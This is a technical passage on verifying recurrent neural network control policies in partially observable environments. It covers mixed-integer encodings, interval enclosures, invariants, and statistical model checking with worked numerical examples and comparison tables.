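Akintunde and colleagues use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which consist of linear inequalities over real and whole-number variables. A ReLU is not linear, but one yes/no variable $\delta$ is enough to describe it. Let $x$ be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and $y$ its output, and suppose that $x$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$. The constraints are

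$$y \geq x,\qquad y \geq 0,\qquad y \leq u\,\delta,\qquad y \leq x - l\,(1-\delta),\qquad \delta \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first and fourth constraints give $y = x$ when $\delta = 1$, and the second and third give $y = 0$ when $\delta = 0$. The wrong value of $\delta$ makes the constraints contradictory. For example, if $l = -4$, $u = 6$ and $x = 2$, setting $\delta = 0$ would require $y$ to be at least 2 and at most 0.

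A policy with 64 hidden ReLUs needs 64 yes/no variables per step, or 640 for ten steps. A good solver rules out many combinations of their values at once, but the fixed-horizon problem is still NP-hard.

### How many steps solvers can handle

Akintunde and colleagues tested a policy with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to keep it upright. They required the pendulum to lean no more than a small angle to the left after a given number of steps. The solver found a violation for three steps and a limit of $\pi/70$, or about 0.0449. When the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the policy keeps pushing it left until it reaches an angle of $-0.046$.

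How the unrolled network handles its inputs greatly affects its size and the solving time. One version multiplies all observations by the input weights at the start and carries the results forward until they are needed. The other carries the raw observations forward. A pendulum observation has two numbers before multiplication and 16 after, so carrying the raw observations makes the network smaller. For eight steps, the smaller version had 4,970 variables instead of 11,130, and the solver took less than a second instead of four to twelve minutes.

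Both versions encode the network again from the first step for every new action. Ten actions therefore require $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ copies, which contain 3,520 hidden units for a 64-unit policy. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) keep the variables for the previous hidden state and add one copy per step, which reduces the number of yes/no variables for the hidden units to 640.

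Hosseini and colleagues compared both methods with their own on a simulated lunar lander in uncertain wind. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the lander's angle had to be within a given limit after a given number of steps. The times below are for three such limits.

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
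| 6 | Over 10,000 s | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | Over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues report a gain of about an order of magnitude over the 2023 method, but their figures at ten steps show a factor of about four. Ten steps was the longest horizon in this test, and an agent needs at least 18 moves to travel between opposite corners of the ten-by-ten grid.

### Enclosing the hidden states in a box

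A faster method keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each number the network computes. These bounds form a box that contains every hidden state the network can reach. At each step, the verifier computes a new box from the old one by taking the smallest and largest possible value of every weighted sum and applying the ReLU to both. This takes about as long as running the network a few times.

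Hosseini and colleagues show what can go wrong with a small network. It reads two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and two units compute

$$y_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1),\qquad y_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2).$$

A recurrent unit, which starts at $z_0 = 0$, then adds up their difference:

$$z_t = \mathrm{relu}(z_{t-1} + y_1 - y_2).$$

Suppose the policy takes the unsafe action when $z_t$ is above 2. The bounds are as follows.

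| Step | Bounds on $y_1$ | Bounds on $y_2$ | Bounds on $z_t$ | Actual $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

The box grows at every step, although $z_t$ never changes. The difference $y_1 - y_2$ equals $-2x_1$ if $x_2$ is at least $x_1$, and $-(x_1 + x_2)$ otherwise. It is never positive, so $z_t$ stays at 0. The upper bound comes from combining $y_1 = 1$ with $y_2 = 0$, but no input produces both. Only $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ give $y_1 = 1$, and then $y_2$ is also 1.

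The method is still sound, because the box contains every value that a real run can produce. At steps 1 and 2 the whole box is safe, so every run is safe. At step 3 the box includes unsafe values, but the verifier cannot determine whether any run reaches them, so it returns "unknown". It could report a violation only if the entire box were unsafe.

In the lunar lander test, boxes alone settled every check at steps 1 and 2 in about a tenth of a second. They settled one of the three checks at step 3 and none after that.

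Boxes can also speed up an exact solver. In the example, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$ and the solver does not need a yes/no variable for that ReLU. Hosseini and colleagues remove such variables before calling the solver, which accounts for their advantage over the 2023 method.

### Tighter enclosures

We can tighten the bounds by dividing the inputs into smaller ranges and treating each combination of ranges separately. Halving the ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives four smaller boxes. In each box, $y_1 - y_2$ is at most 0.5, so $z_3$ is at most 1.5 and the check for step 3 succeeds. With $m$ slices per input, the bound on $z_t$ grows by $1/m$ per step, which proves safety for $2m$ steps but never for all steps. The number of boxes also rises quickly with the number of inputs, and halving the ranges of 40 inputs gives $2^{40}$ boxes, or about a trillion.

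Another option is a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities that can each involve several units. In the example, $y_1 \leq y_2$ holds for every input, and adding this inequality to the bounds shows that $z_t$ never rises above 0, for any number of steps. In a large network, it is harder to know which inequalities will help. ReLUs can also map a polytope to several pieces, and a single polytope that covers all the pieces usually includes points outside them.

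*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which describe many such pieces at once with the help of yes/no variables. The user limits the number of these variables. A higher limit gives a tighter enclosure, and a high enough limit makes it exact. The paper's example is a network of ten hidden neurons, trained to approximate the behaviour of a simple moving object steered by a separate controller. The enclosure at step 5 shrinks as the limit rises. However, using all the variables needed for an exact enclosure brings back the exponential number of combinations that a solver faces after unrolling.

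### Hidden states that no history produces

The impossible combination in the example reflects a general problem with boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) explains that they admit combinations of hidden values that no interaction with the environment can produce. A verifier that starts the next step from such a combination may find a violation that the agent could never commit. The error can also grow over time, because each box is computed from the previous one.

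The gap is especially wide in a finite POMDP, which has only finitely many observation sequences of a given length. A deterministic policy can therefore reach only finitely many hidden states in that many steps, but a box that contains two of them also contains infinitely many points between them.

Some policies depend on these gaps. The network that checks a Minsky machine's run uses the update $h_t = \frac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$, and its values lie in four separate ranges between 0 and 4/3. An interval from 0 to 4/3 also contains 0.5, which no sequence of zeros and ones produces. The network's tests are designed for the four ranges, and their results at 0.5 are meaningless. With this interval alone, a verifier cannot rule out the unsafe action even if the machine runs forever and the policy is safe.

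According to Marzari and colleagues, most existing methods check how much a recurrent network's output can change when its inputs vary slightly over a fixed number of steps, and do not address feasibility. The field also has no standard benchmarks for verifying behaviour over many steps, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

### Proving safety with an invariant

An invariant is an enclosure that covers runs of every length. It is a set of pairs of environment state and hidden state that contains every starting pair and that no step can leave. If every pair in the set is safe, the policy is safe forever. The verifier has to check only one step from each pair in the set, because if no single step leaves the set, no run that starts in it ever does. In the example with $y_1$ and $y_2$, the condition $z = 0$ is an invariant.

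Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, look for bounds that grow in proportion to time. In their example, one recurrent unit computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{relu}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

for inputs between $-3$ and 3, starting from 0. The requirement is that the output, which equals $h_t$, stays below 16 for five steps. The method guesses a bound of the form $h_t \leq \alpha t$ and makes two checks on a single copy of the network, with the old hidden state as an extra input:

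- If $h_{t-1}$ is at most $\alpha(t-1)$, is $h_t$ at most $\alpha t$?
- Does the bound keep the output below 16 up to step 5?

For $\alpha = 2$, the first check fails because an input of 3 can raise the value by more than 2. For $\alpha = 4$, the first check succeeds, but the second fails because the bound at step 5 is 20, which is too weak. For $\alpha = 3$, both checks succeed, since the bound at step 5 is 15. The program finds a suitable value by raising $\alpha$ when the first check fails and lowering it when the second fails.

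With several recurrent units, the bounds depend on one another. Raising the bound on one unit can invalidate the bound on another unit that receives its value. Jacoby and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer solver to choose all the bounds of a layer together.

The network does not grow with the horizon, because time is one of its inputs. On a small network, the program proved a requirement over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling program by Akintunde and colleagues did not finish within 24 hours. On six larger networks that identify speakers by voice, it proved in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%) that small changes to a recording could not move the second-ranked speaker ahead of the first. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

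These larger networks had about 220 neurons, but at most eight recurrent units per layer. The program also succeeded less often over longer horizons, because its bounds keep growing while the actual values usually do not. The bounds eventually pass any fixed limit, so this kind of proof normally covers only a chosen number of steps.

### Invariants for an agent and its environment

Jacoby and colleagues verify a network without an environment that responds to its outputs. Hosseini and Lomuscio prove that an agent stays in a safe region of its environment forever. They assume that the agent has stayed in the region so far and compute a set containing every action the policy could take next. They then check that every action in the set, taken anywhere in the region, keeps the agent inside.

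The check can fail even when the policy is safe. Suppose an agent walks back and forth along a corridor of five cells and turns around at each end. The agent uses both "left" and "right", and the algorithm does not record which action it takes in which cell. The algorithm therefore also considers taking "right" in the last cell, which leads out of the corridor, although the agent never does this. For this reason, the check can prove that a policy is safe but not that it is unsafe.

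Hosseini and colleagues pair environment states with hidden states and search for an invariant in two ways. The first search begins with the starting pairs and adds those the system can reach in one step, then two, and so on. It succeeds when a step adds no new pairs. The second search begins with all pairs, including unreachable ones, and repeatedly applies the update to the whole set until only safe pairs remain. It also checks that the first few steps of real runs are safe.

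The two searches can give different results. Take the update

$$h_t = \mathrm{relu}(\tfrac12 h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

with inputs between 0 and 1, a starting value of 0, and a requirement that $h_t$ never exceed 3. The first search finds upper bounds of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Every step adds new values, so the search never ends. If hidden values can be at most 10, the second search finds upper bounds of 6, 4 and 3, and then stops. Any value is therefore at most 3 after three steps, and the values in the first three steps of a real run are below 2. The policy is safe forever.

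The cart-pole experiments described earlier used both searches. For the policy with one layer of 32 units, the program proved the strictest limit on the pole's angle, $\pi/40$, in 41 seconds, but it ran out of time on two of the wider limits, $\pi/30$ and $\pi/10$. A pole that stays within $\pi/40$ also stays within any wider limit, so the proof for $\pi/40$ also establishes the other two. A user can save time by trying the strictest limit first.

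### When the search finds no invariant

Every safe policy has an invariant, namely the set of all pairs that its runs can reach, but this set may be too complicated to describe. The programs above search for sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and some safe ReLU policies with exact arithmetic have no suitable set of this kind. If every such policy had one, a program could confirm all of them by testing each possible description in turn, which no program can do.

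A failed search therefore does not show that the policy is unsafe, because the policy may have an invariant of a form the program does not try. The user can try more flexible bounds, which make each check take more computation, or train another policy that is easier to verify.

### Random transitions and thresholds

The methods accept different environments and requirements.

| Method | Environment | Requirements |
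|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | One possible next state for each action | A condition after $k$ steps, or "until" within $k$ steps |
| Jacoby and colleagues | None; each input stays in a fixed range | Limits on the output up to a chosen step |
| Hosseini and Lomuscio | Several possible next states, without probabilities | The same as Akintunde and colleagues, plus "always" for runs of any length |
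| Hosseini and colleagues | Several possible next states, without probabilities; one or more agents | Any LTL formula, though the result can be "unknown" for runs of any length |

The three methods with an environment also require piecewise-linear dynamics, or an approximation of them. None of the four accepts a probability threshold.

They can still be useful for a POMDP if one ignores the probabilities and considers only which transitions are possible. If no possible run leads to a crash, the probability of a crash is 0, and the policy meets any upper bound on that probability. But a policy that can crash may still meet its requirement. The policy from the halting-problem example crashes with probability 1 in 78,125, well below a limit of 10%. On the grid, a worst-case analysis has to assume that the obstacle might move towards the agent at every step, so it can reject a policy that reaches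 the goal with probability 0.99.

For a softmax policy, this worst-case analysis is almost useless. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so every path in the POMDP is possible whatever the network has learned. If some sequence of actions can lead to a crash, the analysis reports a violation for every softmax policy.

A solver could calculate the probability of a bad run by finding all the bad runs one at a time and adding up their probabilities. Over a fixed horizon this gives the exact answer, but there may be exponentially many bad runs. One could instead get an upper bound by dividing the hidden states into boxes, treating each box as a memory node, and assuming the worst case whenever hidden states in the same box lead to different actions or different boxes. This resembles the worst-case calculation for environments with uncertain probabilities. But with 64 hidden units,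 even cutting each unit's range in half gives $2^{64}$ boxes, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

Marzari and Marchesini also object to yes/no verdicts, because two policies may violate the same requirement at very different rates. They therefore sample the hidden states that the policy reaches to estimate how common violations are.

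## Estimating the probability of a violation by sampling

The most direct way to estimate how often a recurrent policy violates its requirement is to simulate it. A program draws a starting state and random transitions from the POMDP, feeds the observations to the network, and checks after a fixed number of steps whether the run violated the requirement. Researchers call this statistical model checking. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for neural policies, Deep Statistical Model Checking, which uses only the actions the network outputs and never analyses its weights. The method therefore works on networks with LSTM layers, softmax outputs and 32-bit arithmetic, all of which complicate proofs.

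### When no run fails

Suppose a policy violates its requirement with an unknown probability $p$ in each run. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the violation probability $p$ were about $3/n$ or larger, the chance of $n$ clean runs would be at most about 5%, since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. After $n$ clean runs, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about $3/n$. For example, 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 0.001. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not rule it out.

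The number of runs grows in inverse proportion to the tolerated probability.

| Tolerated probability of a violation | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

The confidence level describes how often a single test gives a wrong result, so the chance of at least one wrong result grows with the number of tests. If a designer tests 20 policies that each fail with probability 0.001 per run, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 3,000 runs. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test needs 99.75% confidence, which takes about 6,000 runs.

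### When some runs fail

The grid task tolerates failure in up to 5% of runs, so a good policy may fail now and then. Suppose 30 of 1,000 simulated runs fail. A standard bound, which Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 and Wassily Hoeffding later generalised, puts the true probability within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed 3%, with confidence $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.043, so the failure probability could be as high as 7.3% and the test is inconclusive. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, runs from about 2.0% to 4.3% and confirms the requirement from the same data.

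Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, recommend Clopper–Pearson intervals. They found that many tools use approximations whose intervals miss the true probability more often than the stated confidence level allows. For example, the textbook formula computes the width of the interval from the observed failure rate, so after ten runs without a failure the width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the policy never fails. Another mistake is to keep simulating until the interval is narrow enough, because the decision to stop then depends on the same random results as the estimate.

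Sampling still has difficulty showing whether a policy meets the threshold when its true probability of success is very close to it. *SOCRATES* (2020), a platform for analysing neural networks, lets the user set a margin around the threshold within which either verdict is acceptable. With a threshold of 0.95 and a margin of 0.01, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.955 may pass or fail the test.

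### Why the number of observation sequences does not matter

Ten steps on the grid allow up to $2^{80}$ observation sequences, but the formulas above do not depend on this number. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare the situation to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the number of people interviewed, not the size of the population. Three thousand runs without a violation cover at most 3,000 sequences, but the bound of 0.001 applies to the total probability of all sequences that lead to a violation, however many there are.

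The speed of sampling doesn't contradict the hardness results for exact probabilities, because sampling gives up the precision that makes the exact problem hard. In the environment that produces one random bit per column, an integer program with 80 columns and a single solution gives a crash probability of $2^{-80}$. Simulation will correctly place this probability near 0, but it would take about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ runs without a crash to lower the upper bound to $2^{-80}$.

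### RNN-ProVe

Marzari and Marchesini sample hidden states instead of whole runs. In their method, RNN-ProVe, the user chooses an environment state, such as a cell next to an obstacle, and an undesired action, such as moving into the obstacle. The method then estimates what share of the hidden states with which the agent could arrive there would make the network choose that action. It works as follows:

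1. While the policy trains, the method records pairs of environment state and hidden state. It uses them to train a classifier that recognises feasible pairs.
2. For the chosen environment state, it draws hidden states at random from their whole range and keeps the ones that the classifier accepts.
3. It runs the network on each of these with the matching observation and calculates the share that lead to the undesired action.

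The error margin has three parts,

$$\varepsilon = \hat e + \varepsilon_{\text{clf}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ver}},$$

where $\hat e$ is the classifier's error rate on $M$ held-out examples, $\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}$ allows for chance in measuring that rate, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}$ allows for chance in the final sample of $N$ hidden states. Hoeffding's bound gives the sample sizes:

$$M \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{clf}})}{2\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}^2}, \qquad N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\text{ver}})}{2\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}^2}.$$

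The risks $\delta_{\text{clf}}$ and $\delta_{\text{ver}}$ add up to the total risk of error. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time and the target is a margin of 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, one can set both remaining margins to 0.02 and both risks to 0.0005. Each sample then needs about 10,400 examples.

Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on two tasks. In the first, one agent crosses a grid with fixed obstacles and sees only the adjacent cells. The undesired behaviour is an action that leads to a collision. In the second, two agents must push a box together, and each should push when it stands in front of the box. The result given for this task is the worse agent's. The policies use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler.

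For comparison, the RNN-ProVe paper adapts an existing verifier for recurrent networks, which calculates the share of violating hidden states without sampling, and gives it the same classifier. It also tests sampling without a classifier. The table gives the average share of violations. RNN-ProVe's margins are for 99% confidence and a million random draws.

| Task | GRU units | Adapted verifier | Sampling without classifier | RNN-ProVe |
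|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | Time-out after 45 min | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | Not applicable | Not tested | 1.18% ± 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | Not applicable | Not tested | 1.73% ± 2.12 |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every case, evidently not counting the time to train the classifier. On the two smaller grids, its estimates agree closely with those of the adapted verifier. Sampling without the classifier gives far higher estimates, because most of the hidden states it tests cannot occur. On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also replace the classifier with an exact feasibility test, which changed the adapted verifier's result only from 1.43% to 1.44%.

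In the three larger environments, the margin exceeds the estimate. The result for the 16 × 16 grid is compatible with any share from 0 to 3.4%. More samples would help only a little, since the classifier's error rate accounts for 1.64 percentage points of the 2.61-point margin.

### What the percentages measure

RNN-ProVe's percentage counts every accepted hidden state equally, however often the policy reaches it, so it is not a failure rate per run. If 13% of the hidden states at some cell lead to a collision, but the policy arrives there with one of them only once in a thousand runs, collisions at that cell are rare. Conversely, if only 1% lead to a collision, they could still account for half of all arrivals. The method therefore cannot check whether a policy succeeds with probability at least 0.95. It is better suited to finding where a policy can fail. On the 8 × 8 grid, it found violations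 concentrated in particular cells near obstacles, although the policies had earned high average rewards in training.

The margins also depend on how well the classifier's measured error rate applies to the hidden states the method samples. Marzari and Marchesini measure that rate on held-out examples, but the method draws hidden states at random from the whole range, and the classifier may err more often on these.

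In a finite POMDP, the feasible hidden states are isolated points with no volume, so a random draw will practically never hit one exactly. The classifier accepted 13% of the draws on the 4 × 4 grid, so it must accept a region around the recorded hidden states. The estimate covers that region, and it can miss a dangerous hidden state that the policy did not reach in training but reaches after deployment.

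### Rare violations

Simulating whole runs avoids the classifier, but it can still miss a rare failure. The policy from the halting-problem proof crashes in one run out of 78,125, so there is a 96% chance that 3,000 simulated runs contain no crash. The resulting upper bound of 0.001 on the crash probability is correct, but a million runs after deployment would produce about 13 crashes. The designer would need about 234,000 simulated runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

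Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The simulator makes dangerous events more likely than they really are and gives each run a weight that corrects for the change. In the halting-problem example, a crash requires the right one of five symbols at each of seven steps. If the simulator produces the right symbol with probability 1/2 instead of 1/5, one run in 128 ends in a crash on average. Each crash gets the weight $(0.2/0.5)^7 \approx 0.0016$, so the weighted average still estimates the true probability of 1 in 78,125. However, the designer has to know which symbols are dangerous, and finding them is the hard part of verifying this policy.

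### When the simulator is wrong

Like exact proofs about a POMDP, all these bounds apply only to the modelled environment. If the real obstacle moves towards the agent more often than the simulated one, even a million simulated runs without a violation may give a misleading bound. Small errors add up over a run, as they do when a controller imitates a network. If the real transition probabilities for any event differ from the simulated ones by at most 0.001 at each step, a bound of 0.001 in simulation becomes about 0.04 over 40 real steps.

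Data from the real environment can help correct the error from an imperfect simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial of a robot with a simulation of the same situation, measures how much the results differ, and uses the difference to correct a much larger set of simulations. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, so most of them were still necessary.

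*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) certifies a new policy before deployment, using runs of an older, safe policy in the real environment. The method gives more weight to runs whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. Its guarantee covers an unlimited series of policy updates and remains valid whenever the designer checks the results. This kind of reweighting requires that the older policy sometimes take the actions the new one is likely to take, since otherwise the data contain no evidence about their effects.

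### Requirements on endless runs

A simulated run is finite, but $\Box\neg\text{crash}$ covers runs of every length. Suppose a policy crashes with a probability of one in two million at each step. If the run never ends, the policy will crash with probability 1. Over 1,000 steps, however, its crash probability is only 0.0005, and there is a 22% chance that 3,000 runs of that length contain no crash.

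Daca and colleagues show when a simulation of a finite Markov chain can stop. Their method detects when a run keeps revisiting a set of states and appears unable to leave it. The user must know the smallest positive transition probability in the chain. If that probability is 0.01 and the run has visited every state in the set 500 times without leaving, the chance of having missed an exit is about $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%.

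This method works poorly for recurrent policies because each state of the chain pairs an environment state with a hidden state. The policy that counts its steps in 32-bit arithmetic does not repeat a hidden state until its count stops at 16,777,216, so the method can't identify a set of revisited states before then. Softmax also gives some actions tiny probabilities, which increases the number of visits needed. If the smallest transition probability is one in a million, Daca and colleagues' criterion requires about five million visits to each state for the same confidence.

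*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves a related limit for learning in an environment with unknown transition probabilities. If no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies an LTL formula, no finite number of interactions can guarantee a nearly optimal policy. In the paper's example, one action leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise the state stays the same. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of revealing which action leads to the goal.

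The theorem is about finding a policy, but the example also matters for checking one. A policy that always takes the same action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 or 0, and 10,000 simulated steps would usually not show which. A verifier who knows the POMDP can settle this case from the transition probabilities. No such shortcut works for every recurrent policy, because the network's hidden state can also cause a rare change of behaviour.

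### Whether this counts as verification

Researchers disagree about whether statistical results count as verification. *SOCRATES* calls statistical model checking a formal verification technique. *SMC-ES* (2026) calls control policies "formally verified" if a random search found no violation. That result shows, with a chosen confidence, that the violation probability is below a chosen limit. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) states that testing and simulation cannot provide formal guarantees, but it also lists probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals as types of formal guarantee.

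Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "sound". In the strict sense, a sound method never declares a requirement met when it is not. A test with 95% confidence sometimes does, so it is not sound in this sense. Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability.

Reducing the remaining risk of error takes relatively few extra runs. For a bound of 0.001, going from 95% confidence to 99.9999% raises the number of clean runs from about 3,000 to 13,800. A stronger objection is that more runs do not help if the samples come from the wrong distribution. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) favours statistical methods because they scale to large models, but states that their reliability depends on the distribution sampled. The workshop report adds that probabilistic guarantees are hard to combine in larger systems.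 For example, if ten components each have a guarantee with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten hold may be as low as 50%.

Marzari and Marchesini reply that exact worst-case verification of recurrent policies is computationally infeasible and poorly suited to policies that depend on their history. Their adapted verifier returned no result for the 16 × 16 grid, and exact solvers and enclosures of the hidden states can also be inconclusive. A statistical bound may therefore be the only result available to a user who needs to decide about such a policy.

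Sampling is most convincing as an alternative to exact verification when the requirement sets a probability threshold over a fixed horizon. A requirement to succeed with probability at least 0.95 allows a failure probability of up to 0.05, which simulation can estimate. But if a crash must have probability 0, no number of crash-free runs can confirm that the policy meets the requirement.
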